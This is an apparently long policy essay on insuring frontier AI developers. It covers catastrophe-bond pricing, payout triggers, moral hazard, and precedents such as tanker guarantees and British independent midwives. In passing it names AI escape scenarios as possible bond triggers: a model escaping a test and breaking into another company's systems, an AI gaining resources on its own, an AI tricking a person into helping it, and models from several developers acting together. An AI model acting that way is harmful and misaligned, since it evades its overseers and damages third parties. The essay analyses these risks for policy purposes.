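Investors usually compare a bond's coupon with its expected loss, the share of their money they expect to lose in an average year. The average coupon on new bonds in the second quarter of 2026 was 6.63 per cent, or 2.29 times the expected loss, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 per cent for an AI bond. Their coupon of 10 to 14 per cent is five to seven times that, because they expect investors to charge more for a risk they do not understand.

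The table shows the yearly coupon on a $500 million bond if a disaster would use up all the money.

| Chance of a total loss each year | Expected loss | Coupon at 2.29 times | Coupon at 5 times | Coupon at 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $5 million | $11 million | $25 million | $35 million |
| 2 per cent | $10 million | $23 million | $50 million | $70 million |

Cyber catastrophe bonds suggest that the higher multiples are realistic. They protect insurers against a very large cyberattack or outage, a risk with almost no record of catastrophic losses. The insurer Beazley sold the largest one so far, for $300 million, in three parts with different levels of risk (Artemis, *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far*).

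| Part of Beazley's bond | Expected loss | Coupon | Coupon divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 million | 0.82 per cent | 7 per cent | 8.5 |
| $100 million | 1.31 per cent | 9 per cent | 6.9 |
| $60 million | 2.05 per cent | 10.5 per cent | 5.1 |

At these rates, a $500 million AI bond with a 1 per cent chance of total loss would cost at least $35 million a year, rather than the $25 million it would cost at a fixed five times expected loss. Investors also accept lower returns for less risk. The safest part of Beazley's bond has an expected loss 60 per cent lower than the riskiest part, but its coupon is only a third lower. That discount is still bigger than under the fully backed insurance policy priced earlier, where the same reduction in risk would lower the premium by about an eighth.

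Investors will buy a risk with little history if the return is high enough, and the extra return they demand can shrink as they get used to the risk. The first cyber bonds paid investors much more than property bonds with a similar expected loss. Artemis reported that brokers at Gallagher Re say this "innovation premium" is steadily eroding. The rating agency AM Best also says it has fallen but not disappeared, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

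The market for cyber catastrophe bonds is still small. Beazley had $670 million of them by December 2025 (Gallin, *Beazley closes $300m cyber catastrophe bond*, 2025). Sponsors then issued no new cyber bonds of this standard type for most of 2026, largely because ordinary reinsurance had become cheaper, according to *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Artemis, 2026). Beazley returned to the market in November, seeking at least another $200 million (Artemis, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*, 2026).

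AI disasters might also involve deliberate harm, but investors already accept that risk. Pool Re, which reinsures terrorism losses in Britain, sold a £100 million bond with a coupon of 5.5 per cent, only 2.18 times the bond's expected loss, according to Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro*.

### When to release the money

Reti and Weil consider three triggers for a bond's payout. A bond could pay out when a court awards damages, when AI losses across the industry pass a set total, or when someone records a defined event, such as an AI system independently gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. They expect investors and developers to find out by experiment which trigger works best.

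Parametric bonds, whose payouts depend on a recorded event, can pay quickly because nobody has to add up the losses, but the event may not match the harm. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had this problem. The Bank sold $320 million of them in 2017 to help poor countries respond to outbreaks, with triggers based on an outbreak's size, growth and spread between countries. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because they required at least 20 deaths in a second country. They did pay for COVID-19, but only after a wait of at least 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, and the virus had already spread around the world when the scheme released about $196 million in April 2020.

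A parametric AI bond could pay too much or too little. Suppose it paid $500 million whenever a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face would have triggered the full payment despite causing modest damage. But the bond would pay nothing if a terrorist used a publicly available model to create a disease, because no model would have escaped.

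Disputes over whether AI caused an event could also delay payment. A reader who commented on Reti and Weil's essay asked what would happen if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, if models from several developers acted together, or if a person released a biological weapon that AI had helped obtain. A trigger based on industry-wide losses would avoid the need to blame one developer, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. Such a trigger would also weaken each developer's reason to be careful, as Reti and Weil acknowledge, because all developers would share the cost of one company's failure.

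A court could settle these questions, but a three-year bond might expire long before the case ended. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island finished 24 years after the accident. Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers, so that a recorded failure would freeze the investors' money and a court ruling would release it. This would keep the money safe for victims, but victims would still have to wait for the ruling. Investors would also want a higher coupon if a minor incident could lock up their money for years.

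Most sponsors of existing bonds avoid parametric triggers, which accounted for only about 3 per cent of new bonds by value in the second quarter of 2026. Another 15 per cent used an estimate of the whole insurance industry's losses, and 81 per cent depended on the sponsor's own losses. Beazley's cyber bond also depends on its sponsor's losses. Under the terms Artemis reported when the sale began, the riskiest part would start to pay once Beazley's losses from one event passed $500 million, and would be used up at $600 million. If an attack cost Beazley $540 million, investors in that part would lose 40 per cent of their money, whether a person or an AI model had written the malicious software.

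This works because Beazley has staff who check claims, and because other money pays the first $500 million. A developer that sponsored its own bond would have neither safeguard unless the contract added them. It would be better for an insurer, or the mutual that Trout proposes, to cover the developer and use bonds to reinsure its own largest losses. The bond could pay according to the insurer's claims, and the insurer would still have its own money at risk and a reason to inspect the developer. But victims would still have to wait for the insurer to accept their liability claims or for a court to decide them.

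Bonds like Beazley's also leave some AI-related losses uncovered. In July 2026 the investment firm Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds should withstand the turbulence around Anthropic's hacking-capable model Claude Mythos, because they cover single events and start to pay only after very large losses, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*. Under those terms, if AI helped criminals carry out 100 unrelated attacks that cost $20 million each, such a bond might pay nothing towards the $2 billion total.

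### Why investors should not choose the trigger

Papyshev and colleagues would let each developer write its own trigger and rely on the market to correct bad ones. They expect that if a trigger is too vague or too narrow, auditors will rate it poorly and investors will demand a higher return.

Their own economic model points the other way for narrow triggers. In it, investors lose everything if the harm from an AI system passes a threshold, which has probability *p*. They hold the bond only if it is as attractive as a safe investment:

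(1 − *p*)(1 − e^(−*aR*)) = 1 − e^(−*ar*),

where *R* is what the bond repays per dollar if there is no disaster, *r* is what the safe investment repays, and *a* measures how much investors dislike risk. Suppose the safe investment earns 4 per cent and *a* is 1. A bond with a 2 per cent chance of paying victims must then earn investors 7.8 per cent. If the developer raises the threshold until that chance is only 0.5 per cent, the bond has to earn just 4.9 per cent. On $500 million of bonds, the developer saves about $14 million a year without making its AI any safer.

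Investors have good reason to dislike a vague trigger, since they could lose money unexpectedly, but not a clear trigger that almost never leads to a payout. That kind of trigger could leave victims without compensation, and victims take no part in the sale. If a law accepted bonds as compulsory cover, a regulator would therefore have to write or approve the trigger.

### Hiding an incident or causing one

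A developer could cause or exaggerate an AI incident to collect on a bond, whereas nobody can start a hurricane. If an escaped model did $20 million of damage and the bond paid the developer a fixed $500 million, the developer would gain a net $480 million, not counting the harm to its reputation. The contract could prevent this by paying only for proven harm and sending the money to an independent trustee for the victims.

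If the bond paid victims directly, the developer would still have a reason to hide incidents, because reporting one could raise its coupon and frighten its customers without bringing it any money. Much of the evidence that a parametric trigger had been met would be in the developer's own logs, which investors, like Hugging Face, would have to ask for. The law would need to require developers to keep these logs and give an independent investigator access to them.

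Outsiders might also try to manipulate the trigger. A hacker who knew that one kind of break-in would cost the bondholders $500 million could threaten to carry it out unless they paid a ransom. A trigger that required large, verified losses would be harder to exploit than one that depended only on a model's behaviour.

### A disaster that coincides with a market crash

Investors accept fairly low coupons on hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely cause stock market crashes. An AI disaster would probably make AI companies' shares fall sharply, as Reti and Weil acknowledge. A pension fund with $100 million of AI bonds and $5 billion of technology shares would lose $1.1 billion in a disaster that wiped out the bonds and cut the shares' value by a fifth. It would therefore want a higher coupon than on a hurricane bond with the same chance of loss.

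Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. But that bet would lose money whenever the shares rose, so the coupon would have to cover its cost as well. An investor with a large enough bet would profit from a disaster. The natural buyers of the bonds are investors with little money in AI, and they may be scarce after a long boom.

The same link gives victims a reason to prefer a bond to the developer's own promise to pay, because the government debt held by the separate company would probably keep its value in a crash.

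### Bonds as a condition of a licence

Reti and Weil mention that regulators could require developers to keep a minimum amount of bonds in force as a condition of a licence. They argue that if no investor would buy the bonds at a plausible price, that could be a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

A catastrophe bond's price is a poor guide to the danger, because it also depends on how much money investors have to place. The average coupon on new catastrophe bonds fell from 4.82 times the expected loss in the second quarter of 2023 to 2.29 times in the same quarter of 2026. At those multiples, the coupon on a bond with an unchanged expected loss of 2 per cent would have dropped from 9.6 to 4.6 per cent. Investors might also reject an AI bond because its trigger was unclear or because they already owned too many AI shares. If a licence rule treated their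 refusal as proof of danger, a shortage of buyers could result in a de facto ban.

A rich developer could avoid that outcome by putting its own money into the separate company, which would then be just a trust fund. It could do the same thing less openly by having an affiliate buy its bonds, so the legal test would need to be who finally bore the loss, as it would with captives.

The licence would also need a rule for the period after a disaster. Once a bond had paid out in full, the developer would have no cover until it sold another, and it would have to find buyers just after investors had lost $500 million. It could arrange in advance a second bond that took effect when the first ran out, but it would have to pay both coupons from the start.

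## Oil tankers and midwives: when compulsory cover is not for sale

After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, Congress made shipowners obtain a guarantee that their usual insurers refused to give. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required every tanker entering American waters to have a certificate of financial responsibility, which the Coast Guard issued only if somebody had promised to pay for a spill up to a set amount. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Gambling with Oil Supply* (1994), the amount was $1,500 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's size, so a tanker of 150,000 gross tons needed $225 million. Tankers had until 28 December 1994 to comply.

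Most ocean-going ships buy their liability insurance from the shipowners' mutuals, known as protection and indemnity clubs. The clubs were willing to insure American oil spills. They sold tankers $500 million of cover, and one club had paid $400 million after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But they objected to the form of the guarantee, which required a guarantor to let victims sue it directly and to pay even if the shipowner had broken the policy's conditions or lied about the ship. The clubs also feared that American courts would make a guarantor pay without limit, although they had given guarantees under earlier American laws since 1970. The Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994), the rule that put the requirement into effect, called this fear unsubstantiated.

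### The "train wreck" that did not happen

The shipping industry predicted a "train wreck" in which tankers would stop serving the United States. *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1994) reported that a constituent had told one congressman that insurance could cost $1 million a voyage. The American Petroleum Institute could not see how the owners of two-thirds of tanker capacity would comply without the clubs. In mid-December, the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that 20 to 25 per cent of the tonnage trading with the United States might still lack certificates at the deadline. That put at least 1.7 million barrels of imported oil a day at risk, and some of the uncertified tankers were already on their way.

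Oil shipments continued, with two new companies in Bermuda, First Line and Shoreline, supplying the guarantees. In June 1996 the tanker owners' association Intertanko told Congress that more than half the tanker fleet relied on them. Owners with enough assets in the United States could guarantee themselves. A third scheme failed because shipowners could not or would not set aside the money for letters of credit, according to *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub* (Garfield, 1994).

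The transcript of that 1996 hearing, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (1997), also shows that the cost was far lower than the forecasts. The Coast Guard's worst case was $450 million a year for the whole shipping industry, and the actual figure was about $70 million. First Line's price list started at $25,000 for each of a ship's first 20 calls at American ports in a year, or $500,000 in all, with 15 per cent off for a double hull.

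Smaller companies bore most of the burden. OMI Petrolink, a $50 million business that chartered ships to carry oil from very large tankers into port, spent more than $1 million on guarantees in 1995. It could not pass the cost on to customers because a larger competitor guaranteed itself. Petrolink had a reason to stress the damage, since it wanted Congress to change the rule. But the Petroleum Institute had warned before the rule took effect that it would give rich companies the same advantage.

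### A guarantee that was cheap because others carried the risk

The Bermuda companies could charge so little because they took on very little risk. Every ship they guaranteed had to keep its ordinary club insurance. First Line also required owners to repay any claims it paid for their ships, according to the UK P&I Club's *Circular 2/95* (1995). First Line would lose money only if the club refused a claim and the owner could not repay. Intertanko complained that its members were buying "phantom insurance".

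The money behind the promises was also limited. Shoreline could guarantee up to $395 million for one ship, but its main reinsurance initially stopped at $600 million in total, enough for one full claim and about half of another. A second policy protected the reinsurer when a club had refused to pay, but not if the club refused because the shipowner was insolvent, which is the problem compulsory cover is supposed to solve. Shoreline would have had to repay losses from those refusals over two years through extra premiums.

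The Coast Guard held to its deadline but made it easier for new guarantors to enter the market. It confirmed that their liability stopped at the guaranteed amount, and let up to four of them share a guarantee, with each responsible only for its own percentage. The clubs also gave members the letters that First Line and Shoreline required, and in 1996 the managers of three clubs helped to set up SIGCo, a company that replaced First Line, according to the UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998).

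By 2014 SIGCo covered 11,000 ships and Shoreline 3,750. Prices had fallen, and Shoreline had never had a claim, according to *Merger set to reduce COFR costs* (Mulrenan, 2014). The chairman of the company that managed Shoreline recalled that at the start "everyone was petrified". The clubs still refused to give the guarantees themselves, although one club thought doing so would save shipowners about $40 million a year. A mandate can therefore create new suppliers within months, but their improvised arrangement may last for decades even if a cheaper one is possible.

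### Eighty British midwives

Britain has required all health professionals to have indemnity cover since 2014. This was difficult for independent midwives, who work outside the National Health Service. The Royal College of Midwives had stopped covering them in 1994, according to Nursing in Practice. Members of the group Independent Midwives UK relied on a scheme run by a company called Lucina. In December 2016 their regulator, the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), decided this scheme was inadequate because it could not pay for a catastrophic injury such as cerebral palsy. The NMC (2017) announced the decision in January and said around 80 midwives depended on the scheme.

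The regulator told the midwives that it would remove them from the register unless they declared by 10 January that they would not rely on Lucina when attending births and had other cover. All of them signed, according to Goldsmith Chambers' *Is this the end of the road for Independent Midwives*. A midwife without other cover could still see women before and after the birth. But the regulator said, in a reply quoted in AIMS's *IMUK and the NMC*, that she could not be present during labour, even as a "non-midwife".

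Four midwives asked the High Court to overturn the decision. According to Mama Academy's *IMUK Loses Challenge Against NMC* (2017), two independent actuaries had considered the scheme suitable. The midwives argued that the regulator had to tell them exactly how much cover would be enough, according to *independent midwives liability cover*, a summary by the regulator's law firm, CMS. Mrs Justice Lang upheld the decision in *Beety v Nursing and Midwifery Council* in December 2017, finding it lawful, fair and proportionate, as reported in Griffiths's *High Court upholds NMC's decision on indemnity* (2017). She accepted that a very large claim was unlikely, but held that the risk was real and the possible harm severe.

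The Royal College of Midwives (RCM, 2017) pointed out that some midwives could also keep working by joining the NHS or a small group with adequate insurance, although it acknowledged that the price of insurance might be a significant barrier. A speaker in the *Nursing and Midwifery (Amendment) Order 2017 Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2017) said that one group, Neighbourhood Midwives, had already won an NHS contract.

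Australia took the opposite approach to a similar shortage. Its national law for health professionals, which took effect in 2010, required midwives to have cover, but midwives in private practice could not buy it for home births. Governments temporarily exempted those births, then repeatedly extended the exemption. In return, midwives had to obtain the woman's informed consent and follow reporting and safety rules. The exemption let midwives keep working, but it did not settle who would pay for a lifetime of care if something went wrong. A similar exemption would be harder to justify for frontier AI, because the people a catastrophe might harm cannot consent to the risk.

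### The Strait of Hormuz in March 2026

Ships can lose their insurance cover even when the law has not changed. On 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz. CSIS considers this a major reason ships stopped using the strait. Nearly all the world's major oil terminals require visiting ships to have liability insurance, so an owner cannot simply sail without it.

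The effect of the missing insurance is hard to measure because Iran was attacking the strait with missiles, drones and sea mines, and many owners and crews would have stayed away even with full cover. The effect of losing insurance is easier to isolate in 2012, when the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off cover for most tankers carrying Iranian crude oil. The voyages had not become more dangerous, but Iran's exports fell sharply because terminals would not accept uninsured ships.

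### What decides whether the activity stops

| Case | Obstacle to ordinary cover | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers in the United States, 1994 | The legal terms of the guarantee | New companies supplied it |
| Independent midwives in Britain, 2017 | A fund too small for the largest claims | They had to stop attending births unless they found other cover |
| Home births in Australia, from 2010 | No cover for private midwives | Repeated exemptions |
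| Terrorism in the United States, 2001–2002 | Loss of reinsurance | Some building projects stalled until the state became a reinsurer |
| Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | War | Ships stopped using the strait |

The number of buyers seems to matter a great deal. Suppose one injured child needs £10 million of care. Eighty midwives sharing that bill would owe £125,000 each, whereas splitting it across SIGCo's 11,000 ships would come to about £900 per ship.

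New suppliers also need to know what they have to provide. An insurer could work out a tanker's requirement from its tonnage. The Coast Guard first proposed the rules in 1991, more than three years before the deadline. The midwives learned that their scheme was inadequate but not how much would be enough, and they had only three weeks to sign the declaration. Lucina could hardly have raised new capital in that time without knowing how much it needed.

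Governments also have more reason to help when a stoppage would hurt many people. Losing 1.7 million barrels of oil a day would have raised prices across the country, and the *Oil & Gas Journal*'s editorial assumed that the Coast Guard would delay the rule if new insurers did not appear in time. By contrast, women who lost their independent midwives could still give birth with an NHS midwife, even if that was not what they wanted.

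These cases suggest that a legislature should not expect every shortage to end as the tanker shortage did, though five cases are too few to prove a rule and they differ in many other ways. The tanker guarantors filled a narrow gap in a market that already provided $500 million of insurance for each ship.

### Is a refusal evidence of danger?

Insurers can refuse cover for reasons other than danger, although the public might reasonably conclude that a developer's work was too dangerous if every insurer refused to cover it. The tanker clubs insured spills but rejected the guarantee, so their objection was to its legal terms. The case against Lucina was about the size of its fund, and the regulator did not have to show that any midwife had been careless. Only the refusal in the Strait of Hormuz clearly reflected a sudden increase in danger.

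Whether a risk is insurable depends heavily on what insurers choose to cover, as Trout notes. A better test is what they will sell instead. An insurer that offers a developer $300 million of cover but not $2 billion is probably short of capital. If insurers cover four developers and reject the fifth, they may have found something wrong with the fifth. But if they reject all five on the same day without inspecting any, they have shown little except that they are uncertain.

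Refusing cover can improve safety when the customer is able to fix the problem. Before the year 2000, insurers excluded losses from computers misreading the new date and pressed their customers to repair the software, and the customers knew what to repair. Weil hopes for a similar effect in AI. Insurers would charge more for models they could not evaluate, and this surcharge would act as a tax on secrecy that developers could reduce by opening their systems to inspection. This is persuasive for the part of the price that reflects insurers' ignorance about the developer, but openness would not reduce the part that reflects a worldwide shortage of capital.

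### Who would welcome a halt?

Weil thinks the system is working when a developer has to slow down or change direction because it cannot afford the premium. He would also require cover only for harms that private capital can pay for, so his proposal should not demand insurance that nobody could supply. But even an available policy can stop worthwhile work. The $2 billion policy priced earlier has a premium of $170 million, of which $10 million pays for expected losses and $160 million for capital. A project that would earn $120 million before insurance is worth $110 million after subtracting the expected insured harm, but the developer would cancel it because the premium exceeds its earnings.

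If the same project also carried the small chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from the earlier example, cancelling it would be right, but the premium would hardly change. The developer would cancel the project with or without that risk, so nobody could tell from the cancellation whether the project had been too dangerous.

Some people would welcome a halt in either case. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Someone with this view can reasonably say that a company should not put the public at risk if nobody will back it financially. Even a small chance of extinction would outweigh the profits from almost any project.

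But insurance is a poor way to bring about such a halt. The halt would end when somebody found the money, even if the models were no safer. If the law accepted a developer's own funds, a halt would not affect a company as rich as Anthropic, and it might leave the richest companies with fewer competitors. A legislature that wants to stop a dangerous kind of training should forbid it directly and say what evidence it would need to lift the ban.

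Trout's view that halting all AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory" assumes that AI has large benefits worth preserving. People who expect a catastrophe will not accept that assumption, but Trout's argument is also practical, because a law that stopped a major industry by accident might not last. In 1994 the head of the Coast Guard said that some in the shipping industry believed only a train wreck would force Congress to amend the Oil Pollution Act. A sudden stoppage caused by an AI mandate could likewise lead Congress to repeal the mandate, along with any inspections that depended on it.

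CSIS worries about the businesses that use AI, and thinks insurers are already "regulating by withdrawal". It argues that many businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure, and that widespread exclusions could stop companies from adopting AI. It cites the Geneva Association's finding that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of insurability: the largest possible loss is too great, the frequency of losses is too uncertain, and insurers know too little about what their customers are doing.

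This is a forecast rather than a measured effect. CSIS itself says that most existing business policies still cover AI. Frontier developers have also kept growing with very little insurance, which suggests that a shortage stops an activity only when somebody demands proof of cover. Oil terminals demand it from ships, and CSIS notes that business customers routinely demand it from suppliers. Under a mandate, the state would demand it too. The exclusions therefore make it more urgent to secure a supply of cover before requiring it. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop for AI disasters, modelled on the nuclear scheme. It also proposes that governments license independent organisations to check companies' safety practices, so that insurers would know more about what they were covering.

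### A $2 billion requirement for AI developers

In 1994 some Greek, Norwegian and Swedish shipowners asked for a mandate of exactly this size. They proposed that every tanker bringing oil to the United States should have to carry $2 billion of pollution insurance, and that a new federally chartered insurer should supply whatever the market did not. One of their representatives pointed out that if a small company had owned the *Exxon Valdez*, the spill would have used up the company's insurance and the whole $1 billion federal oil spill fund, and still left huge losses unpaid. The Coast Guard rejected the plan as a solution to the guarantee problem, though the head of the Coast Guard thought it deserved further study.

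A $2 billion mandate for AI would start from a much weaker position than the tanker rule did. No insurer now covers each developer for $500 million. One developer's yearly premium of $170 million would be more than twice what the whole shipping industry paid for its guarantees. A new insurer would have perhaps five customers, even fewer than Lucina had, though they would be far richer.

Those customers are wealthy enough to make a tanker-style guarantee possible. A guarantor could promise victims $2 billion and then reclaim whatever it paid from the developer. In the earlier example of five developers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $2 billion loss, an insurer needed $4 billion of capital and charged each developer $100 million a year. If a developer could repay the money after nine out of ten losses, the guarantor would have only a 0.1 per cent chance a year of losing money on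 each developer. If it could also borrow while waiting for repayment, it would need $2 billion of capital and could charge each developer about $42 million a year.

This would secure money for victims at less than half the price, but it would weaken inspection. The guarantor, like a bank, would mainly check whether the developer could repay, and would care less whether its models were safe. The discount would also go only to rich developers. A company worth $500 million could not repay a $2 billion loss in full, so it would pay nearly as much as for ordinary insurance. Like Petrolink, it would then compete against larger companies with lower costs.

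The outcome could therefore differ between large and small developers. The government would be reluctant to stop the largest ones because so many businesses depend on their models. These developers could also probably meet a mandate that accepted guarantees or their own money instead of insurance. A small developer would be more like the British midwives. It might find no affordable cover, and its customers could switch to a larger company's model, so the government would face less pressure to rescue it.

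Developers might also have a reason to let the market fail. Shipowners owned the tanker clubs, so, as the Coast Guard pointed out, they had chosen to pay outsiders for guarantees their own clubs could have given. If the law relied on AI developers to form a mutual, they could likewise refuse and hope the legislature would back down before the deadline. Trout's threat to force ordinary insurers into a compulsory pool would counter this only if the pool was ready in time.

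The tanker and midwife cases suggest ways to make an accidental ban less likely. The legislature could start with a small requirement, raise it in steps, and announce the amounts and terms several years in advance. It should also decide beforehand what happens if cover becomes unavailable. The British regulator let uninsured midwives continue with lower-risk work, and an AI regulator could likewise let a developer keep running its existing models while forbidding new frontier training runs. This would protect customers from a sudden loss of service, although models already in use could still cause harm.

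### Would training move abroad?

Shipowners could not easily avoid the tanker rule by moving, because it applied to every ship that entered American waters, whatever its flag. A ship without a certificate risked detention and fines of up to $25,000 a day under each of two laws. The United States accounted for about a third of the oil that moved by sea, so most owners could not afford to give up the trade.

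Some owners did leave the tanker business after the Act, and according to an Intertanko official in 1994, they included quite wealthy companies that could afford good ships. These companies probably had the most to lose from the Act's unlimited liability for serious faults, since a company with few assets could lose only what it had. The same could happen in AI if strict liability worried rich and careful developers more than poor and reckless ones. Compulsory cover would reduce this difference by making the poorer companies pay for their risk as well.

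An AI law could copy the tanker rule by requiring cover from any developer that sold its models in the United States, wherever it trained them. Moving a data centre abroad would not exempt a developer unless it also gave up its American customers. A developer that trained abroad could still put Americans at risk before it sold them anything, for instance if a model escaped during testing, so the cover would have to begin with the training run. A regulator would find it harder to check this in another country than the Coast Guard found it to stop a ship at a port.

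The rule would not bind developers without American business. CSIS reports that China's government is making AI insurance cheaper and easier to get to speed up adoption, so a shortage of cover that stopped American developers would probably not stop Chinese ones. Accidents with models trained abroad could still harm Americans, and the developer responsible might have neither an insurer nor any assets that an American court could reach.
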